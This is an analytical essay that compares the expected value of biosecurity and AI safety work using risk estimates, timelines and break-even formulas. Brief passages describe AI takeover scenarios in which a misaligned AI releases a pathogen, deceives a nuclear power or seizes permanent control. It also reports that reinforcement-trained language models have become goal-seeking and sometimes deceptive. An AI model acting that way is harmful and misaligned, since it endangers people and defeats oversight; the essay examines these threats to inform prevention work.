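A very high estimate therefore favours biosecurity over alignment research when most of the remaining chance of a good outcome depends on luck. Moorhouse's commenter held roughly this view, putting the risk of takeover at about 90% and attributing most of the other 10% to exotic factors beyond anyone's control. If he is right, extra alignment research can hardly affect whether humanity survives AI, while preventing a pandemic would keep humanity alive to benefit from any luck.

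Other pessimists might put misalignment at 95% because they expect companies to race each other and skip precautions already known to work. Much of that risk is avoidable, so p could be large. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk fall steeply as effort and political will increase, which suggests a danger of this kind. Someone who moved from AI safety to biosecurity because of such a forecast would be leaving the field where extra effort could change the most.

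### If the effective work is preventing superintelligence

Moorhouse's commenter wanted an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, rather than more work on pandemics. He argued that nobody has shown such systems can be aligned even in principle. Many of the most pessimistic people in the field similarly argue that if a is high because alignment won't be ready in time, the effective work is to prevent or delay the systems that need aligning. The value of f for alignment research is then weak evidence about the value of f for AI policy.

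The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began working on alignment around 2003, has changed its priorities on this basis. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that most of the field was working on questions unrelated to the core difficulties. It therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

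MIRI had previously placed more hope in research. It changed its mind because it grew less confident in a technical solution, and because the public and policymakers took extinction warnings in 2023 more seriously than it had expected. So f for research fell while f for policy rose, which a single value of f for "AI safety" would hide. MIRI still described policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us", and all the other plans it knew of as even less likely to. One staff member disagreed, expecting more over the next one to three years from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation.

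The proposal has since become much more specific. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and MIRI's governance team published an example of a suitable treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how countries would ban dangerous AI research and check each other's compliance. They believe this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

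Delay becomes more valuable relative to biosecurity as misalignment estimates rise, as long as people use the time well. As a rough guide, Gan interprets the AI Futures Project's judgements to mean that a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, or from 25% to 10% in the lower-risk version. The pause would multiply the chance of survival by 2.4 in the first case and by 1.2 in the second.

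If a unit of biosecurity work removes 3% of a 1-in-30 biological risk, and nobody otherwise expects a pause, a unit of advocacy would do as much good at the higher misalignment risk by making a pause 0.07 percentage points (about 1 in 1,350) more likely. At the lower risk, it would have to make a pause about 0.5 percentage points (1 in 190) more likely. A pessimist can therefore justify advocacy with a much smaller chance of success than a moderate can. It is unknown whether a typical grant achieves even the 1-in-1,350 increase, and clumsy advocacy could make a pause less likely.

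A pause also achieves little if nothing improves during it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait before launching a superintelligent system, depending on the initial risk and how quickly safety work reduces it. In his model, an early launch is favoured when progress is very fast, because the risk is soon gone, and also when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The longest worthwhile delays occur when progress is fairly slow but still adds up. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

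Bostrom measures outcomes by the life expectancy of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day while waiting for medical advances that superintelligence might bring, which gives him a reason to hurry. That reason mostly disappears when the measure is humanity's long-term future. The remaining reason to hurry is the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of this background risk.

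A biological risk of 1 in 30 over a century is about 0.034% a year. If safety means the chance of surviving AI, a person who puts misalignment at 95% puts safety at 5%. Another year's delay is worthwhile for them if it raises that figure by more than about 0.002 percentage points. A person who puts misalignment at 5% would need an improvement of 0.03 points, roughly 19 times as large. At the 95% estimate, even very slow progress on alignment would justify delay, unless the pause itself did damage. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

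A successful halt would also make biosecurity more valuable. Humanity would face more years of pandemic risk before it had advanced AI to help with biodefence, and the survival discount would shrink.

A pessimist who thinks alignment research is hopeless should therefore compare biosecurity with the best AI policy work they could do or fund. For a donor, that might be research on verifying a treaty, or an organization that briefs legislators. Someone trained only in machine learning, with no talent for politics, may have no such option. If they also think the remaining chance of a good outcome depends almost entirely on luck, they would probably do more good by helping to prevent pandemics.

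## Which pandemic risks count if advanced AI arrives soon

The biological risk of 1 in 30 used so far covers a whole century, but many people in this debate expect AI to transform the world within a few years. If misaligned AI ends humanity's future in 2030, a pandemic in 2070 can't do any further damage to it, and if AI goes well, aligned systems may have made that pandemic impossible. So the relevant pandemics are those that could happen before or during the AI transition, the period in which AI becomes able to do most important human work and reshapes society.

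The survival discount already excludes futures that AI destroys. To account for the possibility that aligned AI ends pandemic risk, we have to lower b before putting it into the formula.

### From a century to a decade

A risk of 1 in 30 over a century equals a constant yearly risk of 1 − (29 ÷ 30)^(1 ÷ 100), or 0.034%, which adds up to 0.34% over ten years. With R at 10, counting only that decade's risk lowers the break-even probability from 25.6% to 3.3%. Someone who puts misalignment at 10% should therefore switch from biosecurity to AI safety if they come to believe that aligned AI would end biological risk within a decade, even if their other views stay the same.

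But AI may also make the years before then more dangerous. If it multiplies the yearly risk by five, b over ten years is 1.7% and the break-even probability rises back to 14.6%. The table gives results for other windows, with R still at 10.

| Years until AI ends the risk | b, yearly risk unchanged | Break-even | b, yearly risk five times higher | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.51% | 4.9% |
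| 5 | 0.17% | 1.7% | 0.84% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 0.68% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 25.6% |

Total pandemic risk depends only on the number of years multiplied by how many times higher the yearly risk is than Ord's average. Twenty years at five times that average carries the same total risk as his full century.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification, and some forecasters expect the risk to be concentrated in certain periods. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run threats and revised their answers. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, 8% by 2050 and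 10.25% by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%.

The experts thus put about two thirds of the century's risk between 2030 and 2050, and the superforecasters put just under a third there. If the risk were spread evenly from the 2022 tournament to the end of the century, a quarter would fall in those years. If existential risk follows the experts' timetable, assuming a constant rate gives a value of b that is too low for a window running well into the 2030s but about right for one that closes by 2030.

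### Would aligned AI end the danger?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the usual argument for counting pandemic risk over only a short period. An aligned superintelligence would pose no danger itself and could remove the other dangers, so existential risk would stop accumulating once it existed. Following Bostrom, the paper distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed, from step risks, which come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. It treats engineered pandemics as a step risk that comes with a new technology. On that view, aligned AI helps most if it arrives before the dangerous biotechnology does, and a constant yearly rate of pandemic risk reflects uncertainty about when that technology will arrive.

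A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that intelligence removes only some of the obstacles to solving a problem, because people still have to build a solution, pay for it, overcome legal barriers and persuade others to use it. Excellent treatments exist for HIV, for example, but the essay argued that political changes in the United States had taken away the money and clinics needed to deliver them, leading to an estimated 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. It also cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed a great deal, but none of those outcomes occurred.

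The time needed to deploy defences is a good reason to lengthen the window. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, make billions of doses and agree to take them. Factories would have to make air filters for every large building, and electricians would have to install them. The window closes when the defences are in place, which could be years after the AI that designed them arrives.

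Michael Dickens makes a more radical objection in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026). He argues that if humans stay in control of the world, AI can't reliably stop some of them from making a pathogen, and that an AI that could stop them would control all of science and probably everything else. He can't see how a civilization would get complete protection from pathogens without AI having complete control.

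Partial protection would still shrink b considerably. Suppose AI cuts the yearly risk by 90% after ten years. The remaining 90 years of the century then contribute nearly as much risk as the first ten, and b comes to 0.64%. At R = 10, the break-even probability is 6.1% instead of 3.3%, still far below 25.6%. Today's biosecurity work may do little about a pandemic in 2090, so even 6.1% probably overstates the case for biosecurity.

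A commenter on the 2025 essay thought it had answered the less important argument, because AI may be important enough to come first even if it leaves the value of other work intact. In the formula, AI undercuts biosecurity work by lowering b. It outweighs that work if the odds of misalignment exceed R times the odds of a biological catastrophe even when b covers the whole century. With R at 10, anyone who puts misalignment above 25.6% should choose AI safety regardless of timelines. Undercutting decides the choice only for people who put misalignment between 3.3% and 25.6%, though many people are in that range.

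The essay replied that AI can also make other work more valuable. It suggested that would-be attackers today are stopped mainly by a lack of knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, controls on dangerous materials matter more.

### Choosing a window

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the member who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Their biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as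 fast as before.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a slower forecast. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the one Lifland's group uses. According to the note, changing a single parameter in the larger model could move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. But the note dates from February, well before METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, so 2032 now looks cautious.

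Biological risk continues after either date. If AI that outperforms experts arrives around the start of 2028 and the world deploys its defences within two years, the window of risk is about three years from the end of 2026. If research is fully automated in 2032 and deployment takes another five years, the window is about ten years. With R at 10 and the yearly risk five times higher, the break-even misalignment probabilities are 4.9% for the shorter window and 14.6% for the longer one.

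A person who is unsure about the window should average b across the possibilities, because relying on the most likely window can be badly misleading. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to five years, 30% to fifteen, and 20% to the full century because AI might stall or never end the danger. At Ord's yearly rate, and with the same misalignment probability in all three cases, b averages 0.90%, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the full-century case. The break-even probability at R = 10 is then 8.4%, five times the figure for a five-year window.

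Some estimates of biological risk need no adjustment for short AI timelines. Ajeya Cotra wrote that her estimate of 1–3% already accounted for them, because Snyder-Beattie, her main source for it, expected superintelligence about as soon as she did. Reducing her estimate to fit a ten-year window would count short timelines twice.

### How much AI raises the yearly risk

The multiplier of five comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

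OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, though most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply that they should now use the higher figure. They might instead decide that the test was easier than they had thought and is weaker evidence about real attacks.

The forecast also concerns epidemics, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from an existential catastrophe. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar multiplier using a different method, a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and past frequencies. If AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make a complex virus and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing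 those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or one person in every 6,000.

The multiplier for existential risk could be smaller, since helping an amateur copy a known pathogen is very different from helping anyone make one that could end civilization. The other half of Dickens's argument is that it could also be larger. Dickens argues that nobody can make such a pathogen today because the science doesn't exist yet, but that humanity would probably have it within a hundred years even without AI, or by 2036 if AI produces a century of progress in the next decade. General progress in biology would be enough, even if every AI system refused to help with weapons. Governments would also have less time to notice each new danger and respond.

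If AI caused all the risk Ord estimates for a century to fall within ten years, the multiplier would be ten and the break-even probability at R = 10 would return to 25.6%. Dickens doesn't go quite that far, allowing that AI scientists might be safer than human scientists doing the same amount of research.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the argument assumes faster progress in biology but not in the means of managing it. The commenter pointed to computer security, where a short head start lets defenders use a powerful model to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Another thought defenders have the advantage in computer security but saw no such assurance in biology, where they may have to protect most of life on Earth. A third suggested steering AI towards monitoring and defence, which might not hold off the danger forever but "could buy a lot of time".

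People also disagreed about whether anyone could already make a world-ending pathogen. One commenter guessed that states had been able to make one for decades but that none had wanted to. If so, the danger is that AI would give that ability to small groups that do want to make one, which is closer to what the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. A multiplier from that study would then be a better guide to existential risk than it seems.

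The increase also depends on safeguards. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, AI lets half of non-experts make a known virus, and the median expert puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25%. This falls to 0.4% if AI companies keep their models closed and prevent users from getting round the safeguards, and if the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The multiplier on the 0.3% baseline then drops from 4.2 to 1.3, and the break-even probability over ten years with R at 10 drops from 12.5% to 4.3%. A donor who could help to get such a law passed shouldn't assume the lower figure, because it already includes some of the risk reduction that the donation would help to achieve.

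Ord's yearly risk would have to be three to nine times higher to reach Cotra's range of 1–3% within ten years, which suggests that a multiplier of about five is at least plausible. Her range rests on one expert's judgement, though, so this is more a consistency check than independent evidence.

Counting pandemics that people cause with AI's help as misalignment risk (a) instead of pandemic risk (b) can badly distort the comparison. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, written in May 2023, estimated that if AI reached human-level generality by 2070, the risk of existential catastrophe would be 5.7% from losing control of AI and 6.0% from other AI-related disasters, including wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. If half of the 6.0% came from pandemics, b would be 3% and the threshold ratio about 2. Counting the whole 11.7% as misalignment and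 using the unadjusted 0.34% for b would give a threshold ratio of 39.

Both risks also depend on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, points out that if superintelligence arrives later, there will be more years in which early AI may raise the yearly risk of engineered pandemics before anyone has the means to prevent them. It also predicts a lower risk of AI takeover on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and the final stage will probably go more slowly. Dickens also thinks biological risk is lowest in the futures where takeover is most likely.

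Someone might put the probability of misalignment at 40% if the transition took three years and at 10% if it took twenty. With the yearly biological risk five times higher in both cases, the threshold ratios are about 131 and 3.2. Biosecurity has almost no chance of outranking AI safety work in the fast transition and a very good chance in the slow one. Combining a from one scenario with b from the other would give a number that applies to neither.

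### Work that takes too long

A shorter window lowers the value of slow projects by more than the fall in b. If a project takes L years to have any effect and the window is W years long, it can affect only the risk in the remaining years. With a constant yearly risk, its g falls to:

g × (1 − L ÷ W)

In a ten-year window, a stockpile of masks that is ready after two years keeps 80% of its value, so an R of 10 becomes 8. A new kind of vaccine that takes eight years keeps 20%, so R becomes 2. At five times the yearly risk, the break-even probabilities are 12.0% for the masks and 3.3% for the vaccine. If the window is only three years, the vaccine has no value by this measure. The loss is smaller if most of the danger comes late in the window, as it would if AI were steadily improving attackers' abilities.

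SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* applies this to policy. The title refers to a possible jump in AI's biological abilities like the one Anthropic's Mythos model made in computer security. SecureBio wants governments to set up ways to detect such a jump, and to decide who may use the model, before a release forces the decision. It expects the danger to grow gradually, with no threshold that everyone will recognize, so governments could easily start preparing too late.

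Short AI timelines also reduce the value of slow AI safety projects. Forethought notes that outreach to school and university students and support for politicians still in junior offices are worth much less if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035. R therefore falls only if the biosecurity project is slower than the AI safety project it competes with. R might rise for large donors, because Forethought doubts that AI safety could make good use of tens of billions of dollars at short notice. New organizations take time to grow, and new researchers take time to train. Buying masks in bulk doesn't depend on training researchers, though it does require finding factories to make them.

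### When biodefence also stops AI catastrophes

Good defences against disease could also prevent a misalignment catastrophe in which the AI system releases a pathogen. Let the overlap share, φ, be the share of misalignment catastrophes that complete biodefence would prevent. If a unit of biosecurity work removes the same fraction g of these as it does of ordinary biological risk, then:

gain from biosecurity work = g × b × (1 − a) + g × φ × a × (1 − b)

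The second term has no survival discount, because here the work prevents the AI catastrophe itself. Setting this gain against the gain from AI safety work, f × a × (1 − b), and rearranging, AI safety wins when:

a ÷ (1 − a) > [R × b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ (1 − R × φ)

With b at 1 in 30, R at 3 and φ at 10%, the break-even probability rises from 9.4% to 12.9%. The effect is much stronger when R is large.

| Inputs | φ = 0 | φ = 5% | φ = 10% | φ = 20% |
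|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3, b = 1 in 30 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 20.5% |
| R = 3, b = 1.7% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| R = 10, b = 1 in 30 | 25.6% | 40.8% | AI safety never wins | AI safety never wins |
| R = 10, b = 1.7% | 14.6% | 25.5% | AI safety never wins | AI safety never wins |

AI safety work can never outrank biosecurity work once R × φ reaches 1, because g × φ is then at least as large as f. A unit of biosecurity work then removes at least as much misalignment risk as a unit of AI safety work, and it also reduces ordinary biological risk.

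Short timelines reduce b but don't change φ, so the overlap can account for most of the good that biosecurity work does. With a misalignment probability of 25%, a b of 0.34% and a φ of 5%, the work does about five times as much good by stopping AI catastrophes as by stopping the pandemics it was meant for. The case for dismissing biosecurity because AI is coming soon therefore depends on φ.

Nobody has measured how much extinction risk from AI overlaps with biological risk. One forum commenter put the near-term overlap at almost 100%, having concluded that pathogens were the only way an AI could have a decent chance of causing extinction. The commenter had looked into molecular nanotechnology, a favourite alternative in older scenarios, and thought it was at least 60 years away. Someone who works on biological risk disagreed strongly, saying that an attacker with enormous resources could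 use disinformation to exploit the fragility of modern societies, and that even completely solving biological risk probably wouldn't remove the danger. Others in the thread discussed whether an AI could trick a nuclear power into believing it was under attack.

The main objection to a high φ is that a capable AI blocked from one route would take another. Biodefence can prevent the catastrophe only if the AI has no adequate substitute for a pathogen. If half of misalignment catastrophes would involve a pathogen, and in a fifth of those the AI couldn't have succeeded without it, φ is 10%. A barely capable system might have only one workable plan, and that plan's failure could alert people in time to shut the system down, but a superintelligence would have many plans. Biodefence also wouldn't prevent misalignment catastrophes that leave everyone alive but permanently without control.

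Cotra didn't think the overlap tilted her comparison much towards AI, because pathogens are "just one path to AI takeover". The tilt may be larger than she thought. At the middle of her ranges, a φ of 2% lowers the threshold ratio from 16.3 to 12.3, and a φ of 5% lowers it to 9.0. At a φ of 10% it is 6.2, just below the R of 6.9 implied by the staff counts, so the smaller size of the biosecurity field would be enough to justify her advice.

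Biosecurity projects also differ in how much they protect against pandemics caused by AI. Screening DNA orders can catch a dangerous order whether a person or an AI system placed it, and a stored respirator works just as well against a pathogen released by an AI. But a treaty under which governments give up biological weapons would not restrain an AI system that has escaped their control.

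## Where published estimates fall, from Ord to 2026

Comparisons of the two risks usually start from Ord's figures. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the same hundred years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. These estimates give a threshold ratio of 3.2, so someone who accepts both should choose biosecurity only if R is above 3.2. Ord's estimate for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000, is too small to matter here.

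Ord's overall AI risk of 1 in 10 implies about an even chance that people develop artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches human abilities in nearly every domain) this century, because he put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 5 if they do. An even chance was a defensible guess in 2020, but recent forecasts like those of Lifland and colleagues make it look far too low. Someone sure that such AI is coming should use 1 in 5, which raises the threshold ratio to 7.25. Even 1 in 5 may be too low, because it covers arrival dates throughout the century, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous.

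The table shows how the threshold ratio changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Misalignment (a) | Biological risk (b) | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's published figures | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2 |
| f falls in proportion to (1 − a)² | 10% | 3.3% | 2.6 |
| Biodefence would also stop a tenth of misalignment catastrophes | 10% | 3.3% | 2.4 |
| Aligned AI ends pandemic risk after ten years | 10% | 0.34% | 33 |
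| The same, with five times the yearly pandemic risk until then | 10% | 1.7% | 6.5 |
| General AI is certain to arrive this century | 20% | 3.3% | 7.25 |
| General AI is certain, and pandemic risk is five times higher for ten years and then ends | 20% | 1.7% | 14.6 |

The length of the pandemic window affects Ord's ratio most and can change it by a factor of ten. The assumptions about overlap and about the tractability of alignment lower the ratio by a quarter at most.

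Ord gave no new numbers in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He said that none of the estimates had moved far and that pandemics and AI had both seen "lots of changes, but no clear direction". On pandemics, he was encouraged by progress in cleaning indoor air and sequencing unknown pathogens, and by the arrival of several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But he said that governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, that research on making pathogens more dangerous had carried on much as before, and that language models could help attackers.

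Ord welcomed governments' attention to AI but worried that the race now involved the largest companies on Earth. He thought the shift to language models had mixed effects. They learn a great deal about human values from text, and unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book, they were not inherently agents pursuing a goal. The second point is now less reassuring. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Ord discussed how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, has made language models goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive.

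### Two critics of Ord's figures

Ord writes in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, reviewing the figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found this range surprisingly precise for such a speculative subject and thought that some of the estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI could be a hundred times too high, but it can be at most ten times too low.

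Errors of a factor of three can reverse the answer if they go in opposite directions. The threshold ratio is 0.31 if the AI estimate is three times too high and the biological one three times too low, and 38 if the errors are the other way around. Errors in the same direction matter much less, giving a ratio of 3.1 if both estimates are three times too high and 3.9 if both are three times too low. Someone who thinks Ord is generally too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore has little reason to change fields.

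Aird also couldn't tell what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions people deliberately misusing AI and a gradual shift to a future that AI controls. The 1 in 10 might include all of these or only the first. If half of that risk comes from misuse by people whose AI systems obey them, a is 5% and the threshold ratio falls to 1.5.

James Fodor argued that both estimates are far too high, and complained that Ord gives no derivation that anyone could check. Fodor broke each catastrophe into steps and guessed the probability of each step, given the ones before it. For an engineered pandemic, the guesses were:

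- 1% that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible at all
- 10% that making it becomes feasible within a century
- 20% that somebody produces and releases it
- 10% that the public health response fails in every major country
- 10% that tests, treatments and vaccines all come too late

These multiply to 2 in a million. For AI, Fodor gave a 50% chance that general AI arrives within a century, and a 10% chance each that it would gain the power to usurp humanity, have a reason to do so, and either cause extinction or keep control permanently. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%.

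Fodor's threshold ratio is therefore about 250. He cut Ord's AI risk by a factor of 200 but the biological risk by a factor of nearly 17,000, so accepting his criticism in full makes the case for AI safety over biosecurity much stronger. (Whether either risk would then deserve much money is another matter.)

The 1% is probably the weakest number. Fodor justified it by arguing that even the Zaire strain of Ebola, which kills around 90% of those infected, would leave hundreds of millions of survivors, and that making a virus better at spreading tends to weaken it in other ways. One laboratory bred a bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air, and none of the ferrets that caught it that way died. But natural viruses are a poor guide to something like mirror bacteria, which evolution never produced. Raising the 1% to 10% cuts the ratio to 25.

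Fodor's AI estimate is also dated. He thought that deep learning had basic limitations that only substantially new ideas could overcome, and that people would probably simulate a whole human brain before they built general AI any other way. If general AI is certain rather than 50% likely, his estimate doubles and the ratio becomes 500. Fodor warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously, and a ratio of two such numbers is even less reliable.

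### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest attempt to collect many people's estimates of both risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Clancy's pandemic forecasts come from this tournament. Its 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts) first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote up the best arguments on each side.

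Nobody can reward a person for correctly predicting human extinction, so for questions that run past 2030, the organizers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other participants would say, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations, but few people changed their minds.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

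The organizers kept extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because debating how it might happen could produce dangerous ideas. They asked about it in private surveys before and after the tournament. According to Bridget Williams, who summarized the biological results with the institute, the biorisk experts' estimates in the final survey totaled 1.01% by 2100 for natural and engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' estimates totaled 0.012%, including 0.01% from engineered pathogens.

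The threshold ratio is 3.0 for the experts and 32 for the superforecasters, or 38 if only engineered pathogens count. The superforecasters therefore have the stronger case for working on AI safety, even though their AI estimate was an eighth of the experts', because their biological estimate was about one eighty-fourth of the experts'.

Williams describes some of their reasons. Many forecasters doubted that biological weapons have much strategic value, since an attacker can't aim them and has easier ways to kill people. Most teams also started from the historical record, which contains no case of a terrorist group killing large numbers of people with a pathogen.

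The experts' ratio is less reliable than it looks because it combines the AI estimate of 29 AI experts with the biological estimate of only seven biorisk experts. It therefore doesn't reflect the views of any single group. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the tournament, eight were graduate students, and the organizers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Selection may also have affected the experts as a whole. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters.

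Williams also noticed that the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular dangers, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons, even though their overall estimates were far apart. One possible explanation is that the experts were also thinking of an AI system that releases a pathogen by itself. Deaths from such a release belong to a, so removing them from the biological estimate would raise the experts' threshold ratio.

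A different problem with the superforecasters' ratio is that people are bad at choosing between tiny probabilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, but nobody had measured it. If the superforecasters' biological estimate should have been 0.1% instead of 0.012%, the ratio would be 3.8.

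The organizers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. This is easily consistent with the superforecasters' ratio of 32, and it suggests that the experts thought biosecurity was less than about three times as tractable as AI safety. But AI safety was a much smaller field in 2022, so biosecurity's advantage in neglectedness was weaker than it is now.

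### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four results, three on standard tests of language models and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

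Later forecasts had the same fault. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems less than a year later.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who did badly. The results therefore don't show that the experts were also right about extinction.

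A follow-up question offers a more direct way to correct for the mistake. After the tournament, the organizers asked how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if general AI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster went from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1% on this question, and the median AI expert went from 2% to 6%. With the biological estimates unchanged, the threshold ratios become 84 and 6.3.

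But if faster AI also multiplies both groups' biological estimates by five, the ratios drop to 17 and 1.2. The experts' ratio could therefore be higher or lower than it was in 2022, depending on how much AI helps people who want to make pathogens.

The superforecasters, at least, have changed their view of the pace of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by mid-2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

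### Everyone who has estimated both risks

Three other sources give figures for both risks. Participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave medians of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 and 2.05% for extinction from pandemics. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the crowd's estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9% at the time of the tournament, and its 2021 estimate for a pathogen killing more than 95% of humanity was 0.17%. Cotra gave ranges for both risks in October 2025.

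| Source | AI risk | Biological risk | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | 5% | 2.05% | 2.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2 |
| Fodor | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 250 |
| Metaculus | 1.9% | 0.17% | 11 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 1.01% | 3.0 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 |
| Cotra, 2025 | 20–30% | 1–3% | 8.1 to 42 |

Every ratio is above 1, so AI safety outranks biosecurity on all of these estimates if the two fields are equally tractable. If R is 6.9, the ratio of full-time staff in the two fields, biosecurity outranks AI safety on the estimates from Ord, the 2008 conference and the tournament's experts, but not on the others.

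The AI estimate alone is a poor guide to which side someone falls on. Fodor and Cotra are on the same side, although her AI estimate is at least 400 times his. The AI estimates in the table differ by a factor of 600 and the biological ones by a factor of more than 16,000, so much of the variation in the threshold ratio comes from disagreement about pandemics.

### Estimates of AI risk alone

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 cover only AI. Many people call theirs p(doom), for "probability of doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several, following a public warning by Anthropic researchers in September that AI could kill everyone. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave 10–20% on CNN in August, but said anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".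 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10–25%, and Elon Musk about 20%.

The warning that attracted the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%.

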